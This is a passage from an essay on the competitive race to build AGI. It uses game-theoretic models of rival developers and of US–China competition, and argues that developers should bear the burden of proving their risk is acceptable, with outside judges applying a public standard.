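Two rivals may also understand each other perfectly but disagree about the danger. In Abraham and colleagues' model, a race is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain from accelerating (G) is greater than the cost of catastrophic risk (c). Suppose G is 2, A believes c is 3, and B believes it is 1. By their own estimates, A is in an assurance game and B is in a prisoner's dilemma. As in Roussel and colleagues' asymmetric races, one side's unwillingness to hold back is enough to make both race.

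Inspections wouldn't help here, because A's fear of B is justified. B would change its mind only if it came to believe c was above 2. A therefore has reason to share what it knows about the danger, though B may distrust warnings from a competitor that would gain if B slowed down. Evidence from researchers with no stake in either company would be more persuasive.

The United States and China may likewise disagree about what winning the race would bring. According to Transformer, many American policymakers think AGI would bring lasting dominance, while Chinese officials have compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which many countries could use at once. China's main plan for applying AI doesn't mention AGI, and its government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power. But its latest five-year plan mentions exploring paths to general AI, and several Chinese chief executives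 say they are pursuing it. A government with a secret project would also be unlikely to announce it.

The article also draws on a forthcoming paper co-written by Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose work Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite for their view of China. These sources are therefore less independent than they seem.

### Who has to prove what?

A developer usually knows more about its unreleased systems than anyone else, which is a good reason to listen to its estimate of the risk. But it has a financial interest in that estimate. If it thinks the risk is low, it can keep racing with a clear conscience, and if it thinks its rivals are reckless, it can even present racing as a public service.

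Even companies that estimate the risk honestly can start a dangerous race. Suppose racing carries a 20 percent risk of disaster, and five companies will each race if they estimate the risk at below 10 percent. Each has a one-in-five chance of estimating it that low. If their errors are independent, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one company will race. The others may then feel they have to follow, which would let the company that most underestimated the risk decide for all of them.

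Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that experts disagree sharply about how hard it is to make AGI safe, and that decisive evidence can't exist before sufficiently capable systems do. They conclude that it is unwise to race on the assumption that the problem is relatively easy. A developer that races on that assumption exposes other people to the consequences if it is wrong. Since those people haven't agreed to the risk, and the developer holds most of the evidence, the developer should have to show that the risk is acceptable.

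A developer should also have to support its claim that rivals are racing, because it uses that claim to excuse itself from a duty. But it can't inspect their records. The fairest way to divide the burden of proof is for each company to prove its own restraint, so that a rival that refuses without giving a reason can't complain when others doubt it.

Supporters of racing would reverse the burden. They would say that delay may deprive people of medical treatments, so those who want restraint should have to prove that racing is dangerous. How much proof to require depends on the harm each mistake would do. Let h be the harm of wrongly letting a company race, and d the harm of wrongly making it wait. If p is the probability that racing is acceptable, letting it race has an expected harm of (1 − p) × h, and making it wait has one of p × d. The company should race only if

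**p > h / (h + d)**

If wrongly allowing a race is nine times as harmful as a needless delay, the company must show that it is at least 90 percent likely to be right. Someone who thinks both mistakes are equally harmful would require only 50 percent. A needless delay does little harm if it is short and can end as soon as the evidence improves, which justifies demanding more proof.

### The case for a public standard

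A company that judges its own case can always decide that it has provided enough proof. Under a public standard, it would state in advance what level of risk, and what evidence about its rivals, would make it stop, and outsiders would judge whether those conditions had been met. This would make it harder for the company to call the race an assurance game while its rivals are racing and a prisoner's dilemma as soon as they offer to stop. Rivals could also learn from the conditions what they would have to do for the company to stop.

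One objection is that the evidence may have to stay secret. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a race gives developers reason to hide their research from competitors, while public accountability requires openness. A detailed account of why a model is dangerous could also help someone misuse it. The outside judges could examine the evidence in confidence and publish only their decision, but then the public would have to trust them.

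Independent judges may be hard to find, because many experts in such a small field have ties to the companies they would assess. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation that once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. The foundation also funded two of the research organisations that, in Transformer's account, appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on AI. These ties don't show that any of these groups judged wrongly.

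Genuine disagreement about risk is a more serious objection, because outside experts may be as divided as the companies. A standard can still prevent the most optimistic person from deciding alone, though it can't remove the disagreement. Suppose five judges are as error-prone as the five companies in the example, and a company may race only if the median of the judges' estimates is below 10 percent. The chance of wrongly allowing a race then falls from 67 percent to about 6 percent. But if the judges all rely on the same flawed research, their errors won't be independent and the chance will be higher.

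A developer that sincerely believes, with good reason, that its work is safe might still have to stop because the judges disagreed. It would lose time and money, and the public might lose something too. The developer could reasonably ask for the standard to bind its rivals as well, and for a right to appeal if it had new evidence. But it couldn't reasonably ask to be the only judge of its own case, since it wouldn't trust a rival with the same power.
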